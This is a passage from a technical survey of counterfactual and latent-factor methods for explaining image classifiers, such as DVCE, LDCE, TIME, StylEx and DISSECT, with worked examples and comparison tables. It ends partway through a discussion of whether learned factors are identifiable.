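Most later methods therefore search only among images that a generative model can produce, which requires suitable training images but still no labelled attributes. *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (2021) introduces DISC for users who have the classifier but no training data. DISC replaces the generator with image priors, which are general assumptions about what images look like, and constructs the counterfactual progressively. These assumptions rule out fewer images than a generator trained on photographs does. According to *FiRe* (2026), diffusion models have since become a major direction in this field because they capture so much about what images look like.

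### One denoising step with a classifier's gradient

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. To build one, developers add random noise to training images and train a network to predict that noise.

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, use the classifier's gradient to steer this process. Their method, DVCE, adds noise to the original photograph, but only up to step 100 of 200, so that much of the layout survives. Then it removes the noise again. Each step back from a noisy image x_t works like this:

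1. The diffusion network predicts the noise ε. DVCE uses it to estimate the clean image as (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ)·ε) / √ᾱ, where ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as noise increases. For a pixel value of 0.72, with ᾱ = 0.64 and a predicted noise of 0.5, the estimate is (0.72 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.525.
2. The classifier processes the estimated image, and a backward pass gives the gradient of the target class's log-probability.
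3. A second gradient gives the direction that brings the estimate closer to the original photograph.
4. DVCE scales both gradients to length 1 and adds them with weights of 0.1 and 0.15. The result g shifts the mean μ of the ordinary denoising step to μ + Σ·‖μ‖·g, where Σ is the variance that the diffusion model predicts for the step.
5. DVCE draws the next, slightly less noisy image at random from around the shifted mean.

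The first step matters because ordinary classifiers learn from clean images, and their gradients on noisy ones are unreliable. Even with this step, the images hardly changed when Augustin and colleagues tried the method on an ordinary classifier. In one example the target class got a high probability, but the change was again close to an adversarial perturbation.

DVCE solves this by using a second classifier trained to resist adversarial perturbations. It takes the robust classifier's gradient and, if it points more than 30 degrees away from the gradient of the classifier being explained, projects it back to 30 degrees. A direction at 30 degrees has a component of 0.87 along the explained classifier's gradient and 0.5 from the robust classifier.

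This makes it hard to tell which classifier the picture explains. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) measured the angle between the two gradients while DVCE processed 100 images. It was above 60 degrees in about 98% of cases, so the projection is almost always active. They also ran DVCE without the explained classifier, using only the robust one, and this made little difference in the examples they show.

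The angles are weak evidence because the explained classifier still supplies the larger component of the direction. The pictures are more convincing because the explained classifier's gradient alone changes almost nothing visible, so most of what a viewer sees probably comes from the robust classifier and the diffusion model.

Augustin and colleagues computed DVCE's main published scores on a classifier that was already robust and needed no helper, so they aren't evidence about this problem. On that classifier, DVCE produced more realistic images than SVCE, a method that searches the pixels directly. DVCE scored 17.6 and SVCE 25.6 on FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). Both methods reached the target class with average probabilities above 0.93, but DVCE changed the image about two and a half times as much. In a study, 20 users found the changes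 meaningful in 62% of DVCE images and 48% of SVCE images, but considered only 35% of the DVCE images realistic.

### Filtering the gradient instead

Farid and colleagues replaced the robust classifier with a filter. Their method, LDCE, uses a ready-made diffusion model that works on compressed images and can predict noise with or without information about the class. The difference between the two predictions points towards images of that class, so it acts as a classifier built into the generator.

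For each cell of the compressed image, LDCE measures the angle between this difference and the gradient of the classifier being explained. It keeps the gradient if the angle is below a threshold of 45 to 55 degrees, and otherwise sets it to zero. For example, if each cell holds two numbers, a gradient of (1, 0.2) and a difference of (1, 0.5) are 15 degrees apart, so LDCE keeps the gradient. A gradient of (1, 0) and a difference of (−0.2, 1) are 101 degrees apart, so LDCE sets the gradient to zero.

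Farid and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50. The flip rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes to the target class, and the last column measures how much the pixel values changed.

| Method | Flip rate | FID | Pixel distance (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 84.0% | 23.9 | 24 |
| LDCE without the filter | 98.4% | 21.7 | 41 |
| LDCE, generator given a class | 83.1% | 14.0 | 42 |
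| LDCE, generator given a text | 84.4% | 21.0 | 41 |

With the class-based generator, the filter made the images more realistic but lowered the flip rate by 15 points. Some of the lost flips were presumably adversarial, so losing them doesn't matter. But the filter removes everything that conflicts with the generator, including unusual cues that the classifier uses, such as the tennis player's shorts that ResNet50 labelled "racket". A diffusion model has probably learned to associate "racket" only with rackets, in which case the filter would tend to remove the gradient that adds shorts. The unfiltered version might therefore be better for finding this kind of fault, despite its artefacts.

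The text-based version works without a generator trained on the classifier's own data, which its developers consider its main advantage. It needs the target class in words, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and a model trained on images paired with text. The user doesn't have to label any images because the model has learned what the class names mean from other people's captions. This approach can fail for specialised images, such as medical scans, that the generator's training data cover poorly.

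LDCE is also faster. On one graphics card, it took 156 seconds to make four counterfactuals, compared with 210 seconds for DVCE. ACE, an earlier gradient-based method that combines a diffusion model with an adversarial attack, took 184 seconds to make one.

### Doing without the gradient

A user who can only submit images has no gradient to steer with. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, get around this by teaching a text-to-image model new words. Their method, TIME, has three steps:

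1. It learns an invented word that makes Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, produce images like those in the classifier's training set. This uses the training images without labels.
2. It sorts the images by the classifier's predictions and learns another invented word for each predicted class, such as "smiling" faces.
3. It converts the original image into a partly noisy version, using a prompt that contains the word for the current class. Then it removes the noise using the word for the target class, and checks whether the label flips. If not, it tries again with more noise or stronger guidance.

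To learn the new words, TIME needs only one prediction from the classifier per training image. Learning them takes hours, whereas the earlier methods that Jeanneret and colleagues list require days to train a generator. TIME was also faster at making each explanation in their tests, taking 45 seconds per image, compared with 62 for ACE and 163 for DiME, an older diffusion method that generates a clean image at every step to get a usable gradient.

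Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, need even less from the classifier, only its outputs. They use a diffusion autoencoder, which converts an image into a short code, typically of 512 numbers, plus a noise map for the fine details. They take one image, change its code at random many times, and generate an image from each new code. For each generated image, they record the classifier's output and how different the image looks from the original. Then they train a small network to predict both values from the code. They can compute this network's gradient without access to the classifier's, and it gives them a direction in the space of codes. To explain any other image, they move its code along the same direction and query the classifier at several distances.

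The next table compares these methods on CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs. Each cell gives the result for changing "smile", then the result for changing "age". sFID is a version of FID that doesn't reward methods for returning nearly the same image. Face similarity is 1 for an unchanged face.

| Method | Access | Flip rate (%) | sFID | Face similarity | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
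| DiME | gradient | 97.0 / 97.0 | 27.7 / 27.8 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 2.6 / 2.1 |
| ACE | gradient | 95.0 / 95.0 | 20.2 / 21.7 | 0.89 / 0.81 | 1.6 / 1.5 |
| LDCE | gradient | – | 25.8 / 25.6 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 2.4 / 2.1 |
| TIME | queries | 97.1 / 89.9 | 23.8 / 32.9 | 0.79 / 0.63 | 3.0 / 4.2 |
| Global Counterfactual Directions | queries | 97.5 / 96.0 | 7.9 / 10.1 | 0.88 / 0.82 | 2.8 / 4.5 |

Removing access to the gradient lowers the flip rate surprisingly little. It has a larger effect on the last column, particularly for age, where the query-only methods change more than four attributes on average and the gradient-based ones change about two. This makes sense because a gradient indicates which pixels the classifier responds to at that moment, while a learned word or direction changes everything that tends to go with the target class.

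However, the methods differ in their generators as well as in their access to the classifier. TIME and LDCE use general-purpose models, while Global Counterfactual Directions uses an autoencoder trained specifically on faces. Its excellent sFID may be due more to the generator than to its access to the classifier.

Faces are also an easy case, since every photograph has the same layout. On street scenes, where a classifier decides whether a car should stop or move forward, TIME flipped 81.8% of the decisions and ACE flipped 99.9%. TIME changed most of the scene, and its FID was 51.5, compared with about 1 for ACE. ACE's FID is lower partly because it pastes the original pixels back wherever it made no edit, but that doesn't explain the difference in flip rates. On chest X-rays, Global Counterfactual Directions flipped about 91% of decisions on pleural effusion and lung opacity but only 75%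 on lung lesions.

### Which of the edits changed the decision?

Even a realistic counterfactual can leave it unclear which change affected the classifier's prediction. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski et al., 2024) shows a photograph of a jay that an existing method turned into a bulbul. The method altered the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch, and even the copyright caption. A viewer who expects the head to matter will see that it changed and take this as confirmation.

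The loan example has the same ambiguity. The counterfactual (+0.8, −0.4) changes both features, so the applicant can't tell from it whether changing x1 alone would have been enough. Holding x2 fixed shows that a change of +1 in x1 is enough, and holding x1 fixed shows that a change of −2 in x2 would also work.

Sobieski and colleagues apply this idea to images with a method called RCSB. It erases one region, keeps every pixel outside it, and fills the gap with content that the classifier assigns to the target class. It uses a diffusion-type model trained to fill in missing parts, so the classifier always has the intact surroundings as context. The user can draw the region by hand. Otherwise, RCSB computes an Integrated Gradients map, sums the scores within each 16 × 16 pixel square, and selects the highest-scoring squares to cover, for example, 5% of the image.

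The restriction did not make the results worse. Sobieski and colleagues report that RCSB improved FID on ImageNet by up to four times over earlier methods and matched or exceeded their flip rates. Part of the FID improvement is expected because most of the original photograph is unchanged, but sFID, which corrects for this, also improved by up to three times.

They claim that the viewer can now be certain what the new prediction depends on. That is true of the region as a whole, because nothing else changed. But if the region is a bird's head, the colour, beak and eye may all have changed together, and the viewer still has to guess which of them the prediction depends on. The automatic choice of region also inherits the weaknesses of Integrated Gradients, including its dependence on a baseline.

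According to *FiRe*, a fixed region may not fit as the evidence for the target class shifts during the edit. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses masks that adapt to the classifier's gradients and requires no additional training. Adapting the mask avoids forcing the edit into an unsuitable place, but the viewer no longer chooses in advance which part of the image to test, and RCSB's clear answers depended on that choice.

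Sobieski and Biecek tried to solve the problem by scoring the edits after they were made. To score a pixel, they generate a series of images between the original and the counterfactual, divide each change in the classifier's output by the change in that pixel, add up the results, and multiply by the pixel's total change. In one image of a smiling face, the scores were high for changes to the teeth and the tip of the nose, and almost zero for changes to the eyes and a hair clip.

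I would expect such a map to be unreliable, but the reason lies in the formula and not in the example.

The change in output at each step is the same for every pixel, so two pixels that change together get identical scores, even if the classifier ignores one of them. Measuring a single pixel's effect would take a separate query with only that pixel changed.

### How much of the picture comes from the classifier?

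Augustin and colleagues argue that, ideally, all information about the target class should come from the classifier being explained. They therefore chose a diffusion model trained without class labels, although their robust classifier then brought in class information of its own. *FiRe* applies a similar standard and excludes LDCE and TIME from its comparisons because both rely on conditioning beyond the classifier.

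If two smile classifiers gave the same label to every training image, one by looking at the mouth and the other by looking at the wrinkles around the eyes, TIME would sort the images identically and learn the same words for both. The classifiers could affect the result only at the end, when TIME checks whether the label has flipped and possibly tries again. The counterfactual would show what smiling faces have in common, whichever cue the classifier uses.

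Global Counterfactual Directions uses the classifier's responses to altered images, so it could in principle separate these two classifiers. Its weakness is that the direction it finds depends on the source image. When Sobieski and Biecek repeated the procedure for "age" with five source images, all five directions flipped about 96% of decisions but altered the eyes and chin differently. One direction changed the skin and mouth of a woman but mainly the upper lip of two men, perhaps because older men in the data more often have moustaches. Each direction is sufficient to change the decision, but the flip rates give no reason to prefer one over another.

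One way to remove the doubt is to make the classifier part of the generator. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) does this with a layer of human-readable concepts that users can switch on and off. The resulting explanations apply only to the combined model, however, so they don't help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

A counterfactual can suggest a hypothesis about an existing classifier that can be tested on real photographs. Farid and colleagues applied LDCE to images that ResNet50 had misclassified, to find what would have to change for it to classify them correctly. For a young bald eagle, the method added the white head that the species develops only as an adult. Other counterfactuals suggested that the network confuses painted wooden spoons with maracas, and closed-toe sandals with running shoes. They then collected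 50 photographs of each kind from the internet, and ResNet50 misclassified 88% of the eagles, 74% of the spoons and 48% of the sandals. The diffusion model played no part in producing these photographs, so the errors are due to the classifier. The check required only queries to the classifier and a person who could recognise a young eagle.

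## Learning explanatory factors with the classifier as the only supervision

A counterfactual image explains one decision, and a person still has to work out which of its changes mattered. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues wanted a small set of factors that apply to every image in a collection. Changing some of the factors should change the classifier's output, while changing the others should affect only the image's appearance. If the classifier separates handwritten 3s from 8s, one factor might close the open loops of a 3 until it becomes an 8, while another thickens the pen stroke. The method learns these factors from unlabelled images and the classifier's responses to generated ones, without anyone specifying loops or strokes beforehand.

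### Two groups of factors and one objective

The dials are latent factors. The K factors in the first group, called α, should move the output. The L factors in the second group, β, should help to describe the images without moving it. A generator g turns these K + L numbers into an image, and the classifier f turns the image into class probabilities. Training leaves the classifier as it is and chooses g to maximise

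C(α, Y) + λ·D(p(g(α, β)), p(X))

where Y is the predicted class and p(X) is the distribution of the real data. C measures how strongly α influences Y. D measures how well the generated images match the real ones as a collection, and is higher for a better match. In Wachter and colleagues' search, λ multiplied the classification term. Here it multiplies the realism term, so a large λ favours realistic images over influential factors.

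Without D, the generator could produce any pattern that changes the classifier's output, including adversarial ones. Removing C would leave an ordinary generative model, in which a single factor might both close a digit's loops and slant it.

Maximizing C indirectly keeps the influence of β small, although the objective has no term for that influence. C equals the uncertainty about the predicted class minus the average uncertainty that remains once α is known. If β also affected the output, knowing α would leave more uncertainty, and C would be lower.

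### Information flow, and when it equals mutual information

For C, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use information flow, a measure that Ay and Polani introduced in 2008. With sums in place of integrals, it is

I(α → Y) = Σ_α p(α) Σ_y p(y | do(α)) · log [ p(y | do(α)) / Σ_α′ p(α′)·p(y | do(α′)) ]

The numerator is the probability of class y after an intervention that sets α to one value. The denominator is the average of that probability over all values of α. If every intervention gives the same class probabilities, the ratio is always 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the information flow is 0.

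The average causal effect, which the CaCE method uses for labelled attributes, would have been a simpler choice, but it compares only averages. Suppose the probability of a class is 0.9 at α = −2 and at α = 2, but 0.1 at α = 0. Comparing α = −2 with α = 2 gives an effect of zero, even though α affects the class probability. Information flow is positive in this case.

Interventional probabilities are usually hard to get, because they require either an experiment or a causal model. In this method's graph, α and β both have arrows into the image, the image has an arrow into Y, and α and β are independent. That makes information flow equal to mutual information, which needs no interventions:

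1. Setting α to a value leaves β with its usual distribution, so p(y | do(α)) = Σ_β p(β)·p(y | α, β).
2. Observing that α has this value could also tell us something about β, so p(y | α) = Σ_β p(β | α)·p(y | α, β).
3. If α and β are independent, p(β | α) = p(β). The two sums are then identical, and p(y | do(α)) = p(y | α).
4. The denominator becomes Σ_α′ p(α′)·p(y | α′), which is p(y). What remains is the average of log [p(y | α) / p(y)], the definition of mutual information.

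The third step fails if the factors are correlated. Let α and β each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let them agree 90% of the time, and let the classifier output β. Among examples with α = 1, the output is 1 in 90% of cases. Setting α to 1 in every example leaves β unchanged, so the output is 1 in only 50% of cases, the same as when α is set to 0. The mutual information between α and the output is therefore 0.53 bits, while the information flow from α to the output is zero.

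Information flow can also miss a factor that acts only in combination with another. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 when α and β have the same sign. Reversing the sign of α then reverses every decision, but averaged over β, the probability of a 1 is 0.5 whatever α is, so the flow from α is zero. If both factors belong to the α group, C captures the combination, because it measures the group jointly and the two factors together determine the output. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also analyse a variant that conditions on β, which would detect the combination even with one factor in each group.

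### A case with an exact answer

For a simple classifier and a linear generator, the best factors follow from a formula. Let the real data be N numbers, each independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The generator adds up straight-line directions:

x = w_α·α + W_β·β + noise

The noise has variance γ, and each direction has length √(1 − γ). The classifier gives class 1 the probability Φ(a·x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. The vector a is at right angles to the decision boundary and is called its normal. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues derive

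p(Y = 1 | α) = Φ( α·⟨a, w_α⟩ / √(1 + aᵀW_βW_βᵀa + γ‖a‖²) )

The numerator is the distance that α moves the input along the normal, multiplied by the normal's length. The denominator grows when β and the noise also move the input in that direction, which obscures the effect of α.

This example uses two dimensions, a normal of length 2 and γ = 0.1. Each direction then has length 0.949, and β's direction is perpendicular to α's. The next table gives the result at α = 1 for three angles between α's direction and the normal. The last column is the mutual information in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which cannot exceed 0.69 with two classes.

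| Angle to the normal | Numerator | Denominator | Probability at α = 1 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.897 | 1.183 | 0.946 | 0.32 |
| 45° | 1.342 | 1.789 | 0.773 | 0.13 |
| 90° | 0 | 2.236 | 0.500 | 0 |

Turning α's direction away from the normal shrinks the numerator and also increases the denominator, because β's direction turns towards the normal.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that the objective is highest at 0° for every λ above zero. The data are distributed the same way in every direction, so any pair of perpendicular directions reproduces them equally well, and only C affects which pair is best.

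C and D conflict for a classifier that requires two conditions at once, such as a high x1 and a high x2. With two α factors and no β, C is highest when both factors point along the diagonal, the direction in which the output changes most. D is highest when they are perpendicular. A small λ therefore gives two nearly identical factors, and a larger λ spreads them apart. The user chooses λ, so how distinct the factors look depends partly on that choice.

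### Probabilities for the estimate, gradients for the training

A neural generator and an image classifier have no such formula, so the method estimates C by sampling:

1. Draw a value of α from the standard normal distribution.
2. Draw several values of β, generate an image for each, submit the images to the classifier, and average the class probabilities. This gives p(y | α).
3. Do the same for many values of α, and average the results to get p(y).
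4. Average Σ_y p(y | α)·log p(y | α) over the values of α, and subtract Σ_y p(y)·log p(y).

Suppose we generate two images for each of two values of α. The classifier's probabilities of "8" are 0.9 and 0.7 for the first value and 0.1 and 0.3 for the second. These average 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.5 overall, so the estimate of C is −0.500 + 0.693 = 0.193 nats. If the classifier returned only labels, the four results would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the estimate would already be at its maximum of 0.693. A better generator that raised 0.7 to 0.9 would not change it.

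Improving the generator requires the classifier's gradient. D doesn't involve the classifier, but C does. The effect of a generator parameter on C is the product of three rates: how C changes with the class probabilities, how the class probabilities change with the pixels, and how the pixels change with the parameter. The explainer can compute the first and last by itself, but the second is the classifier's gradient.

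For the digits 3 and 8, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues drew 100 values of α and 25 values of β for each α, so every training step used 2,500 generated images. Training ran for 8,000 steps and therefore required 20 million classifier evaluations, each with a backward pass. The classifier had learned from about 10,000 images of these two digits.

One graphics card was enough for a network this small on the researchers' own hardware. But someone who had to estimate the gradient by forward differences would need 785 queries for each 28 × 28 image, or almost 16 billion in total. For comparison, LIME used 10,000 samples per image in the same paper, so 20 million evaluations would be enough for 2,000 LIME explanations. After training, the latent-factor method needs little compute, since a new image requires only one pass through an encoder and a few generated variations.

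### Digits and clothing

For images, the generator g is the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE). The encoder compresses each image into a range of likely factor values, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. The VAE's usual training score, which serves as D, penalises errors in the rebuilt image and also penalises factor values that depart from independent standard normals.

The user must choose K, L and λ, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues give a procedure for it:

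1. Start with no α factors, train for D alone, and add β factors until D stops improving.
2. Turn one β factor into an α factor, and raise λ until D is back near its earlier value.
3. Repeat the second step until C stops growing, and keep the last setting before it levelled off.

The 20 million evaluations cover only one training run, and the whole explanation requires a separate run for each candidate setting.

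For the 3-versus-8 classifier, which classified 99.6% of test images correctly, the procedure gave one α factor (K = 1), seven β factors (L = 7) and λ = 0.05. Changing α turned 3s into 8s and back, and changed the classifier's output as it did so. Changing the β factors altered features such as thickness and slant without affecting the classifier's output. In a second experiment with the digits 1, 4 and 9 (K = 2, L = 2, λ = 0.1), increasing the first α factor curved the left branch of a 4 until it closed into the loop of a 9, while the stem stayed in place.

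O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compare these results with maps from LIME, Integrated Gradients and two other methods. A map can highlight the pixels around a loop, but those pixels also show the stroke's thickness and slant, so the map can't separate these properties. The argument is sound, but the comparison only illustrates it, using one image of a 3 and one of an 8.

In the clothing experiment, the classifier distinguishes t-shirts, dresses and coats in Fashion-MNIST with 95.2% accuracy, and the procedure gave K = 2, L = 4 and λ = 0.05. Information flow was large from the α factors and small from the β factors. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues then replaced one factor at a time in the validation images with a random value. The classifier's accuracy fell substantially when they replaced an α factor but hardly changed when they replaced a β factor.

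The training maximises the flow from α, so the first result mostly confirms that the training worked. The accuracy test is better evidence because the objective never uses the true labels and the test starts from real images. However, the test still relies on the same generator to produce the altered images.

C also limits how much information about the classifier's output the α factors can have missed. In the clothing experiment, C reached 1.03 nats out of a maximum of 1.10 for three classes, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.07 nats, or 0.10 bits. When the uncertainty is this low, the error rate of the best guess is at most half the uncertainty in bits, so someone who knew only the α factors could predict the classifier's output with less than 5% error. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call this a certificate that the generator is large enough.

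The certificate covers only generated images, so a generator that drew unusually clear t-shirts and coats could get a good one without representing the real dataset. In the paper's experiment with a smaller generator, which had 8 filters per layer instead of 64, the α factors still changed the classifier's output and the β factors still did not, but the generated images only weakly resembled the training images.

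### The causal structure that the method assumes

The method uses a built-in causal graph that is the same for every dataset, so interpreting its explanations causally requires assuming that the factors are independent.

For generated images, the assumption holds by construction. The sampling procedure draws α and β separately, so they cannot be correlated, and intervening on α only means giving the generator a different value. The estimate therefore correctly describes how the generator and classifier together respond to α. The assumption is more doubtful for the factor values that the encoder assigns to real images. Training encourages these values to be independent but can't guarantee it, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that encouraging independence more strongly would make the assumed graph more valid.

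Independent factors can also misrepresent how the data came about. The loan applicants have x2 = 0.5·x1 + u. Suppose that x1 and u follow normal distributions with variances 1 and 0.75, which gives x2 a variance of 1 as well. If a linear generator without noise has one α and one β and must reproduce these applicants exactly, C is highest with

- x1 = 0.87·α + 0.5·β
- x2 = β

The score, 2·x1 − x2, then equals 1.73·α, so β has no effect on it. This describes the classifier correctly. But the generator computes x2 directly from β and makes x1 depend partly on β, as though debt determined income. Among the real applicants, income (x1) affects debt (x2).

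This matters when someone uses the explanation as advice. Raising α by 1 raises x1 by 0.87, leaves x2 unchanged and adds 1.73 to the score. If a real applicant raised her x1 by 0.87, her x2 would rise by 0.43, and her score would rise by only 1.30. Every applicant the generator produces is realistic, so the realism term does not reveal this discrepancy.

The factors depend on the data as well as on the classifier. For the correlated applicants, the best α changes x1 alone, but if x1 and x2 were uncorrelated and had the same variance, the best α for the same loan classifier would point in the direction (2, −1) and change both. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues say that the user may train the generator on any dataset and that the explanation then describes what matters within that dataset. Two auditors with different samples of applicants could therefore report different factors for the same classifier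 without either making a mistake. Even on a single dataset, the factors may not be unique, and people may not be able to name them.

They mention factors with their own causal structure as future work. They write that the sampling procedure would still apply, but that learning such factors would be harder.

### One dial, the classifier's own probability

*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2020) has the same two requirements, the output value and the gradient of a classifier with two classes. The user controls a single variable, the classifier's probability, whose range from 0 to 1 is divided into equal bins. An encoder compresses a photograph, and a generator uses the compressed version and a target bin to produce a variation of the photograph whose probability should fall into that bin. Moving through the bins in order produces a series of faces that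 go, for example, from clearly not smiling to broadly smiling.

Their generator is part of a GAN, in which a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones and the generator learns to make that harder. The training loss has two more terms: one compares the classifier's output with the target bin, and the other requires that reversing a change restore the original photograph. Singla and colleagues' explainer for an age classifier needed the last term to keep faces recognizable. A face-recognition network matched 72% of the generated faces to the original person when the term was included and none when it was removed.

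For a classifier that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, the explainer's counterfactuals showed larger hearts for healthy patients and smaller ones for patients with the disease, although heart size was not used to train the explainer.

They also planted a bias in one smile classifier by training it on data in which every smiling face was male, and trained another on balanced data. When the explainer removed smiles, a separate gender classifier detected a change of gender in 35% of images for the biased classifier and 8% for the balanced one. When it added smiles, the figures were 12% and 7%. The explanations therefore contained a trace of the bias, but annotators mostly missed it. Shown explanations of the biased classifier and asked what was changing, they chose "smile and gender" over "smile" for only 12.5% of the images. Singla and colleagues point out that the difference is much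 easier to see next to explanations of the unbiased classifier, which a real user would not have.

A single control combines all the factors that affect the classifier's output. If gender and smile both raise the probability, they change in the same series of pictures, and the viewer has to separate them.

### StylEx: searching a generator for many dials

*Explaining in Style* (2021) separates explanatory factors with StylEx, a system built on the image generator StyleGAN2. StyleGAN2 has a long list of internal numbers, called style coordinates, many of which control one visible property each. An ordinary StyleGAN2 is trained on images alone, so it may miss details that affect the classifier's output. StylEx therefore includes the classifier in training. The generator receives the classifier's output for the original image as an extra input, and a penalty applies whenever the classifier's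 output for the rebuilt image differs from its output for the original.

A search called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that matter:

1. Take a set of images that the classifier doesn't assign to the target class.
2. For every image, move every coordinate up and down, one at a time, and record the change in the classifier's score for that class.
3. Average the changes over the images, and discard coordinates that raise the score in both directions.
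4. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average, and set aside the images for which that change was large enough to explain them.
5. Repeat with the remaining images until none are left or the list is long enough.

With 1,000 coordinates and 100 images, the first round would take 200,000 queries. The search uses only outputs, so only training the generator requires the gradient.

*Explaining in Style* also reports results for an ordinary StyleGAN2 combined with the same search. The table gives the share of 1,000 images whose classification flipped when the search could change up to ten coordinates.

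| Classifier | Ordinary StyleGAN2 | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retina, with or without a diabetic eye disease | 0.0% | 100% |

The method in the first column only needs to query the classifier. On faces, it did almost as well as the method in the second column, presumably because any good face generator already has coordinates for glasses or beards. The gap was largest on retina images. The signs of disease are small, and the generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy eyes, so the search could not find coordinates for disease. Access to the gradient helped most where the relevant detail was subtle. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of gradients, because the generator trained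 without the classifier also lacked the classifier's output as an input.

People could recognise what a coordinate changed in an image. In a study, participants saw two animations of one coordinate and had to pick another example of it, and they were right in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the classifier. When others described in a few words what changed, all of them used "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. For cats and dogs, changing ten coordinates flipped the classification of few images because the two animals differ in so many ways. It took 40 coordinates to flip 94% of them.

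*Explaining in Style* describes the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues as the closest to its own in spirit, but objects that it works only on small images and doesn't demonstrate explanations that change several attributes at once. The first objection is fair, since all the experiments in the 2020 paper used images of 28 × 28 pixels. StylEx, however, drops the division into α and β and the measure of joint influence. Its average change in score estimates the average causal effect, which O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had rejected as an incomplete measure.

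### DISSECT: making the dials differ from one another

A skin cancer classifier might respond to ragged borders, as it should, but also to the marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. An explanation that varies only one factor could show the borders and never reveal the marks. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) therefore extends Progressive Exaggeration from one factor to several. Like the earlier method, it uses the classifier's probability and gradient, which the paper describes as a new form of weak supervision.

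In DISSECT, the user chooses the number of factors. A generator receives an image, the index of a factor and a target probability, and learns to edit the image so that the classifier outputs that probability, changing only that factor. All the factors could still end up producing the same change, so DISSECT trains a second network to identify which factor was changed by comparing the images before and after. If two factors have similar effects, this network makes mistakes, and the training penalises the generator for them.

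The extra network separates factors by how different their effects look, which helps a viewer but differs from the independence that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assume. A factor could still combine two properties, as long as no other factor showed the same combination.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested DISSECT on computer-drawn shapes with six known properties, on faces, and on more than 2,600 artificial skin images, some with surgical markings. They compared it with other explanation methods and with VAEs designed to separate factors, which they modified to use the classifier's signal. They report that only DISSECT did well on all their criteria, including realism, influence on the classifier and distinctness of the factors. They defined the criteria and built several of the competing methods themselves, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

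The four methods ask for almost the same access, and none of them needs labelled attributes or a causal graph from the user.

| Method | From the classifier | Generator | Dials | Images in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | class probabilities, gradient | VAE | one or two α factors, plus β | digits, clothing |
| Singla and colleagues | output value, gradient | GAN | one | faces, chest X-rays |
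| *Explaining in Style* | outputs, gradient during training | StyleGAN2 | the coordinates that a search selects | faces, animals, leaves, retinas |
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues | probability, gradient | GAN | a number set by the user | shapes, artificial skin images, faces |

### Successors, and one without gradients

*Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding* (2024) also uses the division into α and β. Its encoder gives each image a class code, for whatever is associated with the class, and an individual code, for everything particular to that image. The decoder can then combine the class code of one image with the individual code of another to generate a new image. The classifier under study can be used directly in training to classify these new images. Jeanneret and colleagues make a similar division with TIME's invented words.

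*Generative Example-Based Explanations* (Vaeth, Fruehwald et al., 2024) proposes a way to check whether a single generated image is realistic. The D of the 2020 objective can't do this because, like FID, it compares whole collections of images. The paper instead scores each image by its likelihood under a generative model, expressed as the number of extra bits needed to store it compared with the original. A realistic counterfactual should need about as many bits as the original, and an adversarial image many more. The paper defines both as images that are close to the original and get the target class, but only a counterfactual must also be likely under the data.

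*UNBOX* (2026) does without the gradient by moving the search into language. It explains one class at a time:

1. Agents built on a language model write a description of what the class might respond to.
2. A generative model draws an image from the description.
3. The classifier returns its probability for the class.
4. The program sorts the trend of that probability into a few categories. Each category comes with a written instruction that tells the agents how to revise the description.

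The loop repeats until the results stabilize, then returns a ranked list of descriptions. The written instructions are roughly analogous to the step size in gradient-based training.

Unlike the 2020 method, *UNBOX* requires neither the gradient nor data for training a generator, and its results are already in words. It depends instead on two large pretrained models, and it can find only cues that the language model describes and the image generator can draw. The language model might not describe a small sign of disease in a retina, and the image generator might not be able to draw it. In *Explaining in Style*, the generator trained without the retina classifier found nothing.

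## Whether factors learned without labels are unique and can be named

Two auditors could train the latent-factor method on the same classifier and photographs and still get different factors, because training starts from random settings. Factors are identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible set. Definitions of identifiability usually ignore order and scale, so one auditor's first factor can be the other's second, and one scale can run from −1 to 1 while the other runs from −10 to 10. Larger differences matter because the auditors could then give different reasons for the same decisions.

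### Rotated factors produce the same data

Suppose α and β are independent standard normals, as in the 2020 method. Turning them by an angle θ gives two new factors:

- α′ = cos θ·α + sin θ·β
- β′ = −sin θ·α + cos θ·β

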